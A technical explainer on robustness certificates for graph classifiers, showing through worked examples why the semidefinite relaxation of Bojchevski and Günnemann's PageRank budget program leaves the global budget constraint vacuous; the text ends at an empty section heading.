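# Why semidefinite relaxations can be vacuous when certifying robustness to discrete input perturbations

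## Certificates, discrete perturbations and relaxations

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change to a model's input, within stated limits, can alter a given prediction. Such proofs matter most where someone has a motive to tamper with the input, as in fraud detection, where a fraudster can add a few links to a network of accounts. A verifier has to bound the worst damage over every permitted change. That problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so most methods solve an easier one, called a relaxation, which may overestimate the damage but never underestimates it. Linear and semidefinite relaxations are both common, and semidefinite ones are known for their accuracy. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports tighter bounds from one than earlier linear methods had given. Yet a semidefinite relaxation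 can also fail to enforce a constraint at all. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) reports that the standard semidefinite relaxation did not enforce the limit on the total number of edges an adversary could change.

Relaxations remain central to current practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest. This tool computes linear bounds quickly on graphics processors and combines them with branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately.

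### Certificates and worst-case margins

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. The margin over a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's, so the prediction stands as long as every margin stays above zero. The threat model is the exact set of changes that the adversary may make to the input. The worst-case margin is then the smallest lead over a rival that any of those changes can produce:

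worst-case margin = min over allowed inputs of (score of predicted class − score of rival).

If this number is positive against every rival, no allowed change overturns the prediction, and a proof of that is a certificate. Bojchevski and Günnemann define the robustness of a node in a graph this way. Raghunathan and colleagues instead use the largest lead that a wrong class can gain, which must be negative. The two conventions are equivalent, but switching between them swaps minimum with maximum and upper bounds with lower bounds.

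A certificate holds only for its own threat model, so a proof of robustness to two changed edges does not establish robustness to three. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) stress in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* that a failed attack is not a certificate. An attack algorithm tries only some of the allowed inputs, whereas a certificate has to cover all of them.

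### Discrete perturbations and budgets

Much of the work on certificates concerns images, where the adversary may shift every pixel by a small amount and the allowed inputs fill a continuous box. Discrete perturbations cannot be made arbitrarily small, because an edge in a graph is present or absent, a word in a review is kept or replaced by a synonym, and a binary feature is 0 or 1. The natural way to limit such an adversary is to cap the number of changes it can make, and the threat model's cap is called the budget.

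Liu and colleagues give a current definition for graphs. The adversary controls a set F of "fragile" edges and may delete those that exist and insert those that do not. A global budget caps the number of changes in the whole graph, and a local budget at each node caps the number of changes to its incoming edges. If F contains only existing edges, the adversary can only delete edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann use the same two budgets but apply the local one to each node's outgoing edges.

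For other types of data, perturbations are counted differently. For graphs, *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) uses separate budgets for added feature bits, deleted feature bits and deleted edges. For text, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) allows a fixed number of replaced words, each with its own list of permitted substitutes. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, set no budget, so the adversary can replace every word at once.

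The allowed inputs are finite in number, but there are often too many to check. With n on/off switches there are 2ⁿ inputs: 32 for five switches, over a billion for thirty. Jia and colleagues put the number of possible variants of a film review in their dataset at 10³¹ for the median review and 10²⁷¹ for the largest. Cora-ML, a citation graph on which Bojchevski and Günnemann tested their method, has 8,416 edges, so an adversary free to delete any of them can produce 2⁸⁴¹⁶ graphs, a number with 2,534 digits. A budget of at most ten deletions still leaves about 5 × 10³² graphs, too many for a computer to list.

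### A five-edge example

Suppose a node's predicted class leads its only rival by a margin of 1.0 on the clean graph. The adversary can flip up to two of five edges, and each flip lowers the margin by 0.3. Of the 32 possible combinations of flips, 1 + 5 + 10 = 16 are within the budget. Because the reductions add, the worst attack flips any two edges and lowers the margin by 0.6. The worst-case margin is 0.4, which is positive, so the prediction is robust.

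It would not be robust without the budget, since four flips reduce the margin by 1.2. Any valid proof of robustness in this example must therefore use the budget.

In a real graph the effects of flips interact, and nobody can read off the answer like this. Verifiers instead write the adversary's task as an optimization problem. For the five edges, let xᵢ be the damage done through edge i, and let βᵢ be a switch that records whether edge i counts against the budget:

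maximize x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

subject to, for every i,

- 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 0.3
- 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ 1
- xᵢ(1 − βᵢ) = 0

and, over all five edges, β₁ + β₂ + β₃ + β₄ + β₅ ≤ 2.

The product condition is a complementarity constraint, so at least one of its two factors must be zero. If the adversary does any damage through edge i, then 1 − βᵢ must be zero, so βᵢ = 1 and the edge uses a full unit of budget. At most two edges can therefore do damage, each at most 0.3, so the maximum total damage is 0.6, matching the count above.

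Fractional switches do not help the adversary, because setting βᵢ = 0.5 forces xᵢ to zero and wastes half a unit. *Cardinality Minimization, Constraints, and Regularization* (2021), a survey of problems that limit how many variables may be nonzero, treats product conditions of exactly this form and also lets the switches take any value from 0 to 1. The graph problem of Bojchevski and Günnemann has the same structure, with damage variables from a random walk on the graph and switches that serve as counters.

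Only the five product conditions connect damage to the budget, because the limits on xᵢ do not involve the switches and the budget does not involve the damages. Without these conditions, the adversary can leave every switch at zero, use none of the budget, and still do 0.3 damage through each edge. The total is then 1.5 and the apparent margin is −0.5. How well a relaxation enforces the budget therefore depends entirely on how it treats the five products.

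### How a relaxation gives a safe bound

The products also make the problem hard because they make it non-convex, meaning that the midpoint of two permitted points may violate the constraints. For a single edge, (x, β) = (0.3, 1) and (0, 0) both satisfy x(1 − β) = 0, but their midpoint (0.15, 0.5) does not, since 0.15 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.075. Convex problems, in which every such midpoint is permitted, are generally much easier to solve.

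A relaxation enlarges the set of permitted points until it is convex. The larger set still contains every real perturbation, but it may also contain points that match no real perturbation. If g is the adversary's true best gain and U is the relaxed maximum, then U ≥ g. The clean margin is 1.0, so the worst-case margin is 1.0 − g, which is at least 1.0 − U. If 1.0 − U is positive, the worst-case margin is positive too, and the verifier has a certificate without examining any perturbed graph.

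A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. In their relaxation for text, Jia and colleagues replace the handful of points for a word and its substitutes with the smallest box that contains them all. Most points in the box don't correspond to any word, but a model that is robust to the whole box is also robust to every real substitution.

A positive lower bound on the margin proves that the prediction is robust, but a negative one is inconclusive. The prediction may be fragile, or the bound may be negative only because the relaxation allows fictitious options. *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes the second case, in which the enlarged set of outputs extends into the unsafe region although the true set does not, so a robust network is not certified.

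### Linear and semidefinite programs

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. The five-edge problem would be a linear program if it had no products of variables.

In a semidefinite program the unknown is a symmetric matrix X. The objective and the equations are linear in the entries of X, as in the standard form that Epelman sets out in *SDP notes*, and X must in addition be positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite, in symbols M ⪰ 0, if zᵀMz ≥ 0 for every vector z. For a 2×2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places, zᵀMz equals az₁² + 2bz₁z₂ + cz₂², and this expression never drops below zero exactly when

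a ≥ 0, c ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b².

The quantities a, c and ac − b² are the matrix's principal minors, which the textbook *Mathematical methods for economic theory* uses for the same test. With a = c = 1 and b = 2, the matrix fails because ac = 1 is less than b² = 4, and the vector z = (1, −1) confirms this by giving 1 − 4 + 1 = −2. With a = c = 1 and b = 0.5, the matrix passes. The test must include both diagonal entries, because the matrix with a = 0, b = 0 and c = −1 satisfies a ≥ 0 and ac ≥ b², yet z = (0, 1) gives −1.

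Both kinds of program can handle products by replacing each one with a new variable. Let y be the list of all the variables in the problem, which in the five-edge example has ten entries, the five damages and the five switches. The new variables form a lifted matrix Y, whose entry Yᵢⱼ stands for the product yᵢyⱼ. The condition x₁(1 − β₁) = 0 can be written as x₁ = x₁β₁, so it becomes a linear equation that sets x₁ equal to the entry of Y for the pair x₁ and β₁.

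Requiring every entry of Y to equal the product it stands for, Y = yyᵀ, would leave the problem as hard as before. A relaxation uses a weaker requirement. The linear relaxation keeps inequalities that follow from the upper and lower bounds on the two factors. The semidefinite relaxation requires Y − yyᵀ to be positive semidefinite. Every genuine attack meets this requirement, because it makes Y − yyᵀ the zero matrix. With a single variable, the requirement reduces to Y₁₁ ≥ y₁², so Y₁₁ may exceed the true square but may not fall below it.

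Raghunathan and colleagues write the same relaxation differently. They put a 1 in front of the list of variables, call the result v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row). They then drop the rank condition and keep only P ⪰ 0. For one variable, P has 1 and Y₁₁ on its diagonal and y₁ elsewhere, and the 2×2 test again gives Y₁₁ ≥ y₁². In the tutorial *Exactness in SDP relaxations of QCQPs*, Kılınç-Karzan and Wang (2021) attribute this standard construction to Shor. It applies to any problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, including every optimization problem over 0/1 variables with linear constraints.

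### Exact, loose, vacuous and unsound

In the five-edge example, the adversary's true gain is 0.6. A relaxation that returned 0.6 would be exact, which Kılınç-Karzan and Wang call "objective value exactness". A higher bound is loose if it still reflects some limit on the adversary. A loose bound of 0.8 would still certify the prediction, with a guaranteed margin of at least 0.2, but one of 1.2 would not. Some verifiers, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, avoid the problem by searching until they have a definite answer, but exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard in general, so the running time can become very long.

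A relaxed constraint is vacuous if deleting it leaves the bound unchanged. If the relaxed product conditions in the five-edge example were vacuous, the bound would be 1.5 for a budget of two flips, one flip or none, because the budget acts only through the products. A very loose relaxation can also return a bound too high to be useful, so a high bound alone does not show that the constraints are vacuous. Solving again with a smaller budget is more informative. If the bound falls, the budget still has some effect.

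Loose bounds and vacuous constraints don't make a verifier unsound, because U is still at least g. An unsound bound lies below the true gain, so a verifier that relies on it can certify a prediction that an allowed input overturns. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens in practice when methods that are sound on paper are implemented incorrectly. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported success on every instance of one benchmark because of what later proved to be a problem with an external solver. Zhou and colleagues then trained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples and found that several leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, issued false certificates. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition awards 10 points for a correct result and none for an "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect result. Under this scoring, a verifier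 with a vacuous budget constraint would miss out on 10 points for each robust prediction it failed to certify, but the constraint would never incur the penalty.

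## The certification problem in which the failure was found

Bojchevski and Günnemann encountered the unenforced budget while certifying a model that classifies the nodes of a graph. Such a model is given one large graph in which only a few nodes have known classes, and it predicts the rest. In the citation graph Cora-ML, for example, the nodes are 2,995 scientific papers in seven classes, each with a record of the words in its abstract. The training set held only 20 labelled papers per class. Because the model uses the citations as well as the words, an adversary who adds or deletes a single edge can change the predictions for nodes throughout the graph.

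### A model built on PageRank

The model relies on PageRank, a measure of importance that Brin and Page introduced for ranking web pages. Picture a walker who moves over the graph at random. At each step the walker follows one of the current node's outgoing edges with probability α, choosing among them with equal chances. Otherwise the walker teleports, which means jumping to a node drawn from a fixed distribution z. A node's PageRank is the share of steps that the walker spends there in the long run. Let A be the adjacency matrix, in which Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge leads from i to j and 0 if not, and let D be the diagonal matrix that holds each node's number of outgoing edges. The list of PageRank scores is then

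π(z) = (1 − α)(I − α(D⁻¹A)ᵀ)⁻¹z.

Bojchevski and Günnemann omit the transpose sign ᵀ from this formula, but their later equations agree with the version above, which *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* (Csáji, Jungers and Blondel, 2009) also uses. If every teleport leads back to the same node t, the scores are the personalized PageRank of t, written π(eₜ), and measure how strongly each node is connected to t.

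Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, used these scores to get around a limit of ordinary graph neural networks. Each layer of such a network carries information one edge further, so a two-layer network covers only two steps, while the average shortest path between two papers in Cora-ML is 5.27 edges long. Adding many layers blurs the differences between nodes. Their model, PPNP, therefore works in two stages. A neural network first scores every class at every node from that node's own features, without looking at the graph. The model then gives each node a weighted sum of all the nodes' scores, with weights derived from personalized PageRank. (In that paper α is the probability of teleporting, the reverse of the convention here. Bojchevski and Günnemann switch to it as well on their conference poster.)

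For the certificate, Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced PPNP's symmetric weights with the personalized PageRank scores themselves and named the result π-PPNP. They report similar accuracy. Let hᵥ be the predicted class's score minus the rival's at node v, as the neural network computes it before any spreading. The margin at node t is

margin = Σᵥ π(eₜ)ᵥhᵥ.

The numbers hᵥ don't depend on the edges, so an adversary who edits the graph can affect the margin only through the PageRank scores, and the margin is linear in those.

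A graph with three nodes t, p and s shows the effect. Edges run from t to p, from p to t and from s to t, and the adversary may add one from t to s. With α = 0.5 and leads of 0.6, 0.9 and −3.6 at t, p and s, the walker on the clean graph spends 2/3 of the steps at t, 1/3 at p and none at s, so the margin is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. With the extra edge the shares become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and the margin falls to 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.6 = −0.05, which overturns the prediction. The new edge sends the walker to s and also halves the share of steps at p, so PageRank is not linear in the edges, even though the margin is linear in PageRank.

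The approach depends on that linearity, which most graph networks lack. Two of Bojchevski and Günnemann's three NeurIPS reviewers raised this limitation. One noted that the margin is not linear for widely used designs such as graph convolutional and graph attention networks, and the other thought the techniques would be very hard to extend beyond PPNP. The method does also cover two older techniques, label propagation and feature propagation, because both spread fixed scores with the same PageRank matrix. Günnemann later conceded, in a textbook chapter on the robustness of graph networks, that certificates built around one type of model cover only a subset of networks and that a new design will probably need a new technique. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) avoids this limitation by using randomized smoothing, which queries a classifier on many randomly altered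 copies of the input and can certify any graph network. The 2019 method is therefore specialized, but it is relevant here because of the form of the optimization problem it leads to.

### What the adversary may change

The adversary again controls a set F of fragile edges, and the graph's other edges are fixed. Earlier work on PageRank used "fragile" for web links that might be broken. The definition still covers that case, in which there is no attacker and the analyst doesn't know which edges exist.

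If F contains only absent edges, the adversary can add edges but not delete them. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann always fixed the edges of a minimum spanning tree, which keep every node reachable from every other.

bᵥ is the local budget for edges that start at node v, and B is the global budget. Only changes to the clean graph count against these budgets, so keeping an existing edge uses neither. Setting bᵥ to the number of fragile edges at v, or B to the number in the whole graph, removes the corresponding limit.

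For a target node t, the verifier must find the smallest margin over all graphs that satisfy these conditions. Bojchevski and Günnemann turn this into a maximization by giving every node a reward rᵥ = −hᵥ. The adversary then maximizes Σᵥ π(eₜ)ᵥrᵥ, the average reward per step if the walker collects rᵥ at each visit to v. The worst-case margin is minus that maximum.

### Why local budgets allow an exact answer

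A random walk with rewards is a Markov decision process if someone controls where the walk can go. The process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to other states under each action, and the rewards. Here the states are the nodes, and an action at node v picks which of v's fragile edges to include. If v has ten fragile edges, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions at v.

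The problem is still tractable when each constraint concerns the edges of a single node. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* for a webmaster who chooses the links on a set of pages. They showed that a short list of inequalities describes the exponentially many actions. They capped the number of links a page could end up with, whereas Bojchevski and Günnemann cap the number of links changed.

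To solve their version, Bojchevski and Günnemann use policy iteration, which starts from any choice of edges and improves it in rounds. Each round begins by computing, for every node i, the total reward wᵢ that a walker starting at i can expect before the next teleport. These totals solve a system of linear equations:

wᵢ = rᵢ + α × (average of wⱼ over the nodes j that i links to).

The adversary wants that average to be high. Adding an edge from i to a node with an above-average total raises it, and so does deleting an edge to a node with a below-average total. The algorithm calculates this gain for every fragile edge and keeps, at each node, up to bᵢ changes with the largest positive gains. It repeats this until two consecutive rounds choose the same changes.

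In the three-node example, the rewards at t, p and s are −0.6, −0.9 and 3.6, and their totals on the clean graph are −1.4, −1.6 and 2.9. Node t links only to p, whose total is much lower than that of s, so the algorithm adds the edge from t to s. In the next round, wₜ is 0.1 and the choice stays the same. Multiplying wₜ by 1 − α gives the adversary's best average reward, 0.05, so the worst-case margin is −0.05, as found above.

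The greedy choice is optimal because the best edges at node i depend only on the totals at the nodes they lead to, not on how often the walker arrives at i or where the walk began. For a given pair of classes, a single perturbed graph is therefore the worst one for every target node. With K classes, K × K runs of the algorithm yield certificates for all the nodes, or at most 49 runs for Cora-ML. The certificates are also exact, because if the worst-case margin is negative, the algorithm has already produced an allowed graph that changes the prediction.

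Policy iteration could in principle need too many rounds. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers (2011), in *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank*, recall that it needs exponentially many on some specially built decision processes. They also point to polynomial bounds for processes that discount future rewards at a fixed rate, which α sets here, and conjecture that PageRank problems are benign more generally. Bojchevski and Günnemann state that the number of rounds does not depend on the size of the graph, although their proof cites a bound that depends on the number of fragile edges. The running time is polynomial in either case, and in practice a few rounds were enough for 10,000 fragile edges.

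### Why a global budget makes the problem hard

Under a global budget, each change made at one node leaves one fewer for the others, so the adversary has to weigh a large gain at a node the walker seldom visits against a small gain at one it visits often. The best choice now depends on how often the walker visits each node, which in turn depends on the target node and on every other change to the graph.

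Csáji and colleagues, who posed the problem without a budget, had already conjectured that limiting the number of active links would make it NP-hard. A NeurIPS reviewer asked Bojchevski and Günnemann whether a global budget had this effect, and they replied with a proof that it did. The proof uses the Link Building problem, in which a webmaster may add k links from other pages to a given page to maximize that page's PageRank. To express this in their own terms, they make all existing edges fixed and all missing links to the page fragile. They assign a reward of 1 to that page and 0 to all others, let each node change one edge, and set B = k. New links to a page never lower its PageRank, so allowing at most k changes gives the same optimum as requiring exactly k.

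Any method that solves the general problem therefore also solves Link Building, so two hardness results for Link Building apply to the general problem too. First, Link Building is W[1]-hard with respect to k. For a fixed k, trying every set of k links takes time that grows roughly as nᵏ on a graph with n nodes. W[1]-hardness means that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm runs in time f(k) · nᶜ, where f depends only on k and c is a constant. Second, Link Building has no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme unless P = NP. Such a scheme would come within any chosen relative error ε of the optimum in time polynomial in both the size of the graph and 1/ε.

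These results do not rule out cruder approximations. Olsen, Viglas and Zvedeniouk (2012), in *An Approximation Algorithm for the Link Building Problem*, give a greedy algorithm that always gets within a constant factor of the best PageRank, about 5.7 when α is 0.85. This factor is of little use for a certificate, because a margin is a sum of positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel in the cases that matter. For a related task, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove in *Target PageRank* that it is NP-complete to decide whether exactly B added edges can give chosen nodes prescribed PageRank scores, and that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the closest match to within any constant factor.

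Bojchevski and Günnemann's hardness proof covers the general problem of optimizing PageRank under a global budget but, strictly speaking, not the special case that a verifier faces. In Link Building, the walker teleports to a uniformly random node, while in a certificate for node t it always teleports back to t. Nobody has an efficient exact method for the special case either, and Bojchevski and Günnemann used a relaxation instead.

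### The auxiliary graph

Before the budget can enter, the exponential number of actions has to go. Csáji and colleagues had found a way to do this by placing an extra node on every fragile edge, and Bojchevski and Günnemann adapt it. For each fragile edge from i to j they add an auxiliary node vᵢⱼ. The walker at i now chooses with equal chances among all dᵢ outgoing edges, fixed and fragile, whether or not the adversary has included them. If the choice falls on a fragile edge, the walker arrives at vᵢⱼ, where the adversary has just two actions:

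- "on": the walker continues to j with probability α, and otherwise the walk ends;
- "off": the walker goes straight back to i and chooses again.

(The caption of their diagram swaps the two labels, but the text and equations match the version given here.) Fixed edges carry the same factor α as "on" edges, so the end of the walk replaces the teleport.

The detour through an "off" edge doesn't distort the walk, as a short calculation by Csáji and colleagues confirms. Suppose node i has f fixed edges and g fragile ones, of which k are on. On the original graph, the walker should take each available edge with probability 1/(f + k). On the auxiliary graph the walker takes a given available edge at the first attempt with probability 1/(f + g), and returns to i for another attempt with probability (g − k)/(f + g). Summing over all attempts gives

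1/(f + g) × [1 + (g − k)/(f + g) + ((g − k)/(f + g))² + …] = 1/(f + k).

Node t of the example has one fixed edge and one fragile edge that is off. The series there is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and the walker always ends up taking the edge to p.

Each return would let the walker collect the reward at i again, so the "off" action carries a reward of −rᵢ to cancel it. Csáji and colleagues also needed an extra node in front of every ordinary node to handle teleporting. Bojchevski and Günnemann attach α to the moves instead, so they add only one node per fragile edge.

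### The quadratic program

Every Markov decision process has an equivalent linear program, whose variables record how often the walker visits each state and takes each action. With at most two actions per node, this program has only about 2|V| + 3|F| variables and constraints, where |V| is the number of nodes and |F| the number of fragile edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann extend it with the two budgets, using the following variables:

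- xᵥ measures the traffic through node v on the auxiliary graph, including the walker's returns from "off" edges.
- x⁰ᵢⱼ is the traffic from i that meets the fragile edge (i, j) while it is off, and goes back to i.
- x¹ᵢⱼ is the traffic from i that meets this edge while it is on.
- β⁰ᵢⱼ and β¹ᵢⱼ are counters. β⁰ᵢⱼ = 1 records that the edge is off, and β¹ᵢⱼ = 1 that it is on.

The program, with the numbering of the original paper, is:

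- (4a) maximize the sum of xᵥrᵥ over all nodes v, minus the sum of x⁰ᵢⱼrᵢ over all fragile edges (i, j);
- (4b) for every node v, xᵥ = (1 − α)zᵥ + α × (sum of xᵢ/dᵢ over fixed edges into v) + α × (sum of x¹ⱼᵥ over fragile edges into v) + (sum of x⁰ᵥₖ over fragile edges out of v);
- (4c) for every fragile edge, x⁰ᵢⱼ + x¹ᵢⱼ = xᵢ/dᵢ, with x⁰ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and x¹ᵢⱼ ≥ 0;
- (4d) for every node v, (sum of x⁰ᵥⱼ over fragile edges that exist in the clean graph) + (sum of x¹ᵥⱼ over fragile edges that do not) ≤ bᵥ × xᵥ/dᵥ, with xᵥ ≥ 0;
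- (4e) for every fragile edge, x⁰ᵢⱼβ¹ᵢⱼ = 0 and x¹ᵢⱼβ⁰ᵢⱼ = 0, with β¹ᵢⱼ = 1 − β⁰ᵢⱼ and 0 ≤ β⁰ᵢⱼ ≤ 1;
- (4f) (sum of β⁰ᵢⱼ over fragile edges that exist in the clean graph) + (sum of β¹ᵢⱼ over fragile edges that do not) ≤ B.

The objective (4a) adds up the rewards and subtracts those that the walker collects again after an "off" edge. Constraint (4b) sets the traffic through v equal to the traffic from the start of the walk, fixed edges, fragile edges that are on, and v's own "off" edges. Constraint (4c) splits the traffic that reaches a fragile edge between the two actions.

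The three-node example has a single fragile edge, from t to s, which is absent from the clean graph. Node t has dₜ = 2, and the walk starts at t, so zₜ = 1. The two possible graphs correspond to these values:

| Variable | Edge off | Edge on |
|---|---|---|
| xₜ | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| xₚ | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| xₛ | 0 | 1/6 |
| x⁰ₜₛ | 2/3 | 0 |
| x¹ₜₛ | 0 | 1/3 |
| β⁰ₜₛ | 1 | 0 |
| β¹ₜₛ | 0 | 1 |
| Margin | 0.7 | −0.05 |

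With the edge off, half of the traffic through t is returns, so xₜ is 4/3, which is more than any PageRank score can be. The true score is xᵥ multiplied by 1 − kᵥ/dᵥ, where kᵥ is the number of "off" edges at v. For node t, this gives 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, as before.

The local budget (4d) counts edges without integer variables. At node v, every fragile edge receives the same traffic, xᵥ/dᵥ. If the adversary changes three edges there, the left side equals 3xᵥ/dᵥ, and the constraint reduces to 3 ≤ bᵥ. The adversary could split the traffic at an edge between "on" and "off", but never gains by doing so, because some optimal solution uses a single action at each edge. Lines (4a) to (4d) therefore form a linear program that solves the problem with local budgets exactly.

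The same method fails across nodes because their traffic differs. Suppose the adversary deletes one edge at a node where xᵢ/dᵢ is 0.3 and another at a node where it is 0.01. The two values of x⁰ᵢⱼ add up to 0.31, which does not determine the number of deletions. A global count requires a variable that equals 1 for every changed edge, regardless of its traffic, and the counters β⁰ᵢⱼ and β¹ᵢⱼ serve this purpose.

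The products in (4e) are complementarity constraints like those in the five-edge example, and they make the counters match the state of each edge. If any traffic meets an edge while it is off, x⁰ᵢⱼ is positive, so β¹ᵢⱼ must be 0 and β⁰ᵢⱼ must be 1. If any traffic meets it while it is on, these values are reversed. A half-set switch only wasted budget in the five-edge example, but here it is impossible wherever the walker goes, because it would force both x⁰ᵢⱼ and x¹ᵢⱼ to zero, while (4c) requires them to add up to xᵢ/dᵢ. Constraint (4f) adds up the counters that mark a departure from the clean graph, which are β⁰ᵢⱼ for an existing edge and β¹ᵢⱼ for an absent one.

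The counters appear only in (4e) and (4f), so here too the global budget acts only through the products. Setting B = 0 in the example forbids any change. By (4f), β¹ₜₛ = 0, so β⁰ₜₛ = 1. The condition x¹ₜₛβ⁰ₜₛ = 0 then forces x¹ₜₛ to zero, the edge stays off, and the margin is 0.7. Without the two product conditions, the adversary can use the edge while the counters keep the same values, and the margin drops to −0.05.

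The program has two such products for each fragile edge, each multiplying a traffic variable by a counter. The semidefinite relaxation fails because the program does not use the diagonal entries of the lifted matrix Y, since no variable is multiplied by itself in the objective or any constraint.

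## Why the semidefinite constraint is always satisfied

The semidefinite relaxation keeps the linear lines of the quadratic program and changes only the product conditions (4e). Four variables per fragile edge occur in those products: the traffic variables x⁰ᵢⱼ and x¹ᵢⱼ and the counters β⁰ᵢⱼ and β¹ᵢⱼ. Bojchevski and Günnemann collect all of these in one list y and replace each product of two entries by an entry of the lifted matrix Y. The relaxed conditions are:

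- for every fragile edge, the entry of Y for the pair x⁰ᵢⱼ and β¹ᵢⱼ is 0, and so is the entry for x¹ᵢⱼ and β⁰ᵢⱼ;
- Y − yyᵀ ⪰ 0.

With a single fragile edge, Y has four rows and ten distinct entries. The program sets two of them to zero and leaves the other eight free, including all four squares. Because Y is a separate set of variables, the zeros constrain the traffic and counters in y only through the semidefinite constraint.

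### Raising the diagonal

No constraint in the program limits the diagonal entries of Y, so they can always be made large enough for Y − yyᵀ to be positive semidefinite. Appendix 8.4 of Bojchevski and Günnemann's published paper gives this explanation. A NeurIPS reviewer had asked them to explain their remark that the semidefinite constraints are trivially fulfilled.

Large diagonal entries make a matrix M positive semidefinite because adding t > 0 to each of them adds t(z₁² + z₂² + …) to zᵀMz. This term is positive for every nonzero z, and a large enough t outweighs any negative contribution from the rest of the matrix.

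The appendix does not write down a matrix, but a very simple one works. Let Y = tI, with t in every diagonal place and 0 everywhere else. It has the required zeros. Write ‖y‖² for the sum of the squares of the entries of y. Then, for any vector z,

zᵀ(tI − yyᵀ)z = t‖z‖² − (yᵀz)² ≥ (t − ‖y‖²)‖z‖².

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (yᵀz)² ≤ ‖y‖²‖z‖², to show that the semidefinite constraint holds if t is at least ‖y‖².

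This argument holds for any y, so if the adversary picks traffic and counters that satisfy the linear constraints, some Y extends them to a solution of the relaxation. The objective doesn't involve Y, so the relaxation has the same optimum as the program with (4e) deleted, and the product conditions are vacuous.

The semidefinite constraint can hold even when x and β violate the condition xβ = 0. For example, let x = 0.3 and β = 1, so the true product is 0.3. In Y, set the entries for the product to 0 and both diagonal entries to t = ‖y‖² = 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. Then Y − yyᵀ has diagonal entries 1.09 − 0.09 = 1 and 1.09 − 1 = 0.09, and both off-diagonal entries are 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The 2×2 test requires 1 × 0.09 ≥ (−0.3)². Both sides equal 0.09, so the constraint is satisfied.

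If the true squares, 0.09 and 1, were used in place of 1.09, both diagonal entries of Y − yyᵀ would be 0, and the test would fail because 0 is less than 0.09. The semidefinite constraint therefore rules out a false product when the squares are correct. It allows this one because the squares are also false. The entry for x² is 1.09, although x is 0.3.

The same thing happens in the three-node graph with a global budget of zero, where the true margin is 0.7. In the relaxation, the adversary can switch the edge on, which gives x⁰ₜₛ = 0 and x¹ₜₛ = 1/3, and leave the counters at their "off" values, β⁰ₜₛ = 1 and β¹ₜₛ = 0. Then ‖y‖² = 1/9 + 1 = 10/9, and Y = (10/9)I satisfies every relaxed condition. The relaxation therefore returns a margin of −0.05, the same as it would without the budget constraint.

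The conditions in the five-edge example have the form xᵢ(1 − βᵢ) = 0, so the entry for xᵢβᵢ equals xᵢ instead of 0. This does not affect the result, because a switch and its complement are interchangeable. Anstreicher (2007) notes in *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* that the semidefinite relaxation gives the same result after any invertible linear change of variables, including shifts. With all five damages at 0.3 and all five complements 1 − βᵢ at 1, ‖y‖² is 5 × 1.09 = 5.45. The matrix 5.45·I then allows the full damage of 1.5 without using any of the budget.

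### How far a product can stray

Anstreicher's paper also contains a formula for how tightly the semidefinite constraint holds a product in place. For two variables y₁ and y₂ it requires Y₁₁ ≥ y₁², Y₂₂ ≥ y₂² and

|Y₁₂ − y₁y₂| ≤ √((Y₁₁ − y₁²)(Y₂₂ − y₂²)).

The left side is the error in the product. The right side is the geometric mean of the two excesses, the amounts by which the diagonal entries exceed the true squares. For x = 0.3 and β = 1, whose true product is 0.3, the formula gives these ranges:

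| Excess in the square of x | Excess in the square of β | Values allowed for the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 only |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 to 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.7 to 1.3 |

The fifth row is the matrix from the example. An excess of 0.3 in each square would also have been enough. The product is unbounded unless something limits the excesses.

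Anstreicher points out that the semidefinite relaxation can even be unbounded when every original variable has finite limits. Suppose we maximize y₁y₂ with both variables between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 1, but in the relaxation Y₁₂ can be arbitrarily large as long as Y₁₁ and Y₂₂ are a little larger, so the bound is infinite and obviously wrong. The problem is harder to notice in the graph program. Its objective contains no products and the linear constraints keep the traffic finite, so the solver returns an ordinary-looking number.

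### The zero-diagonal theorem

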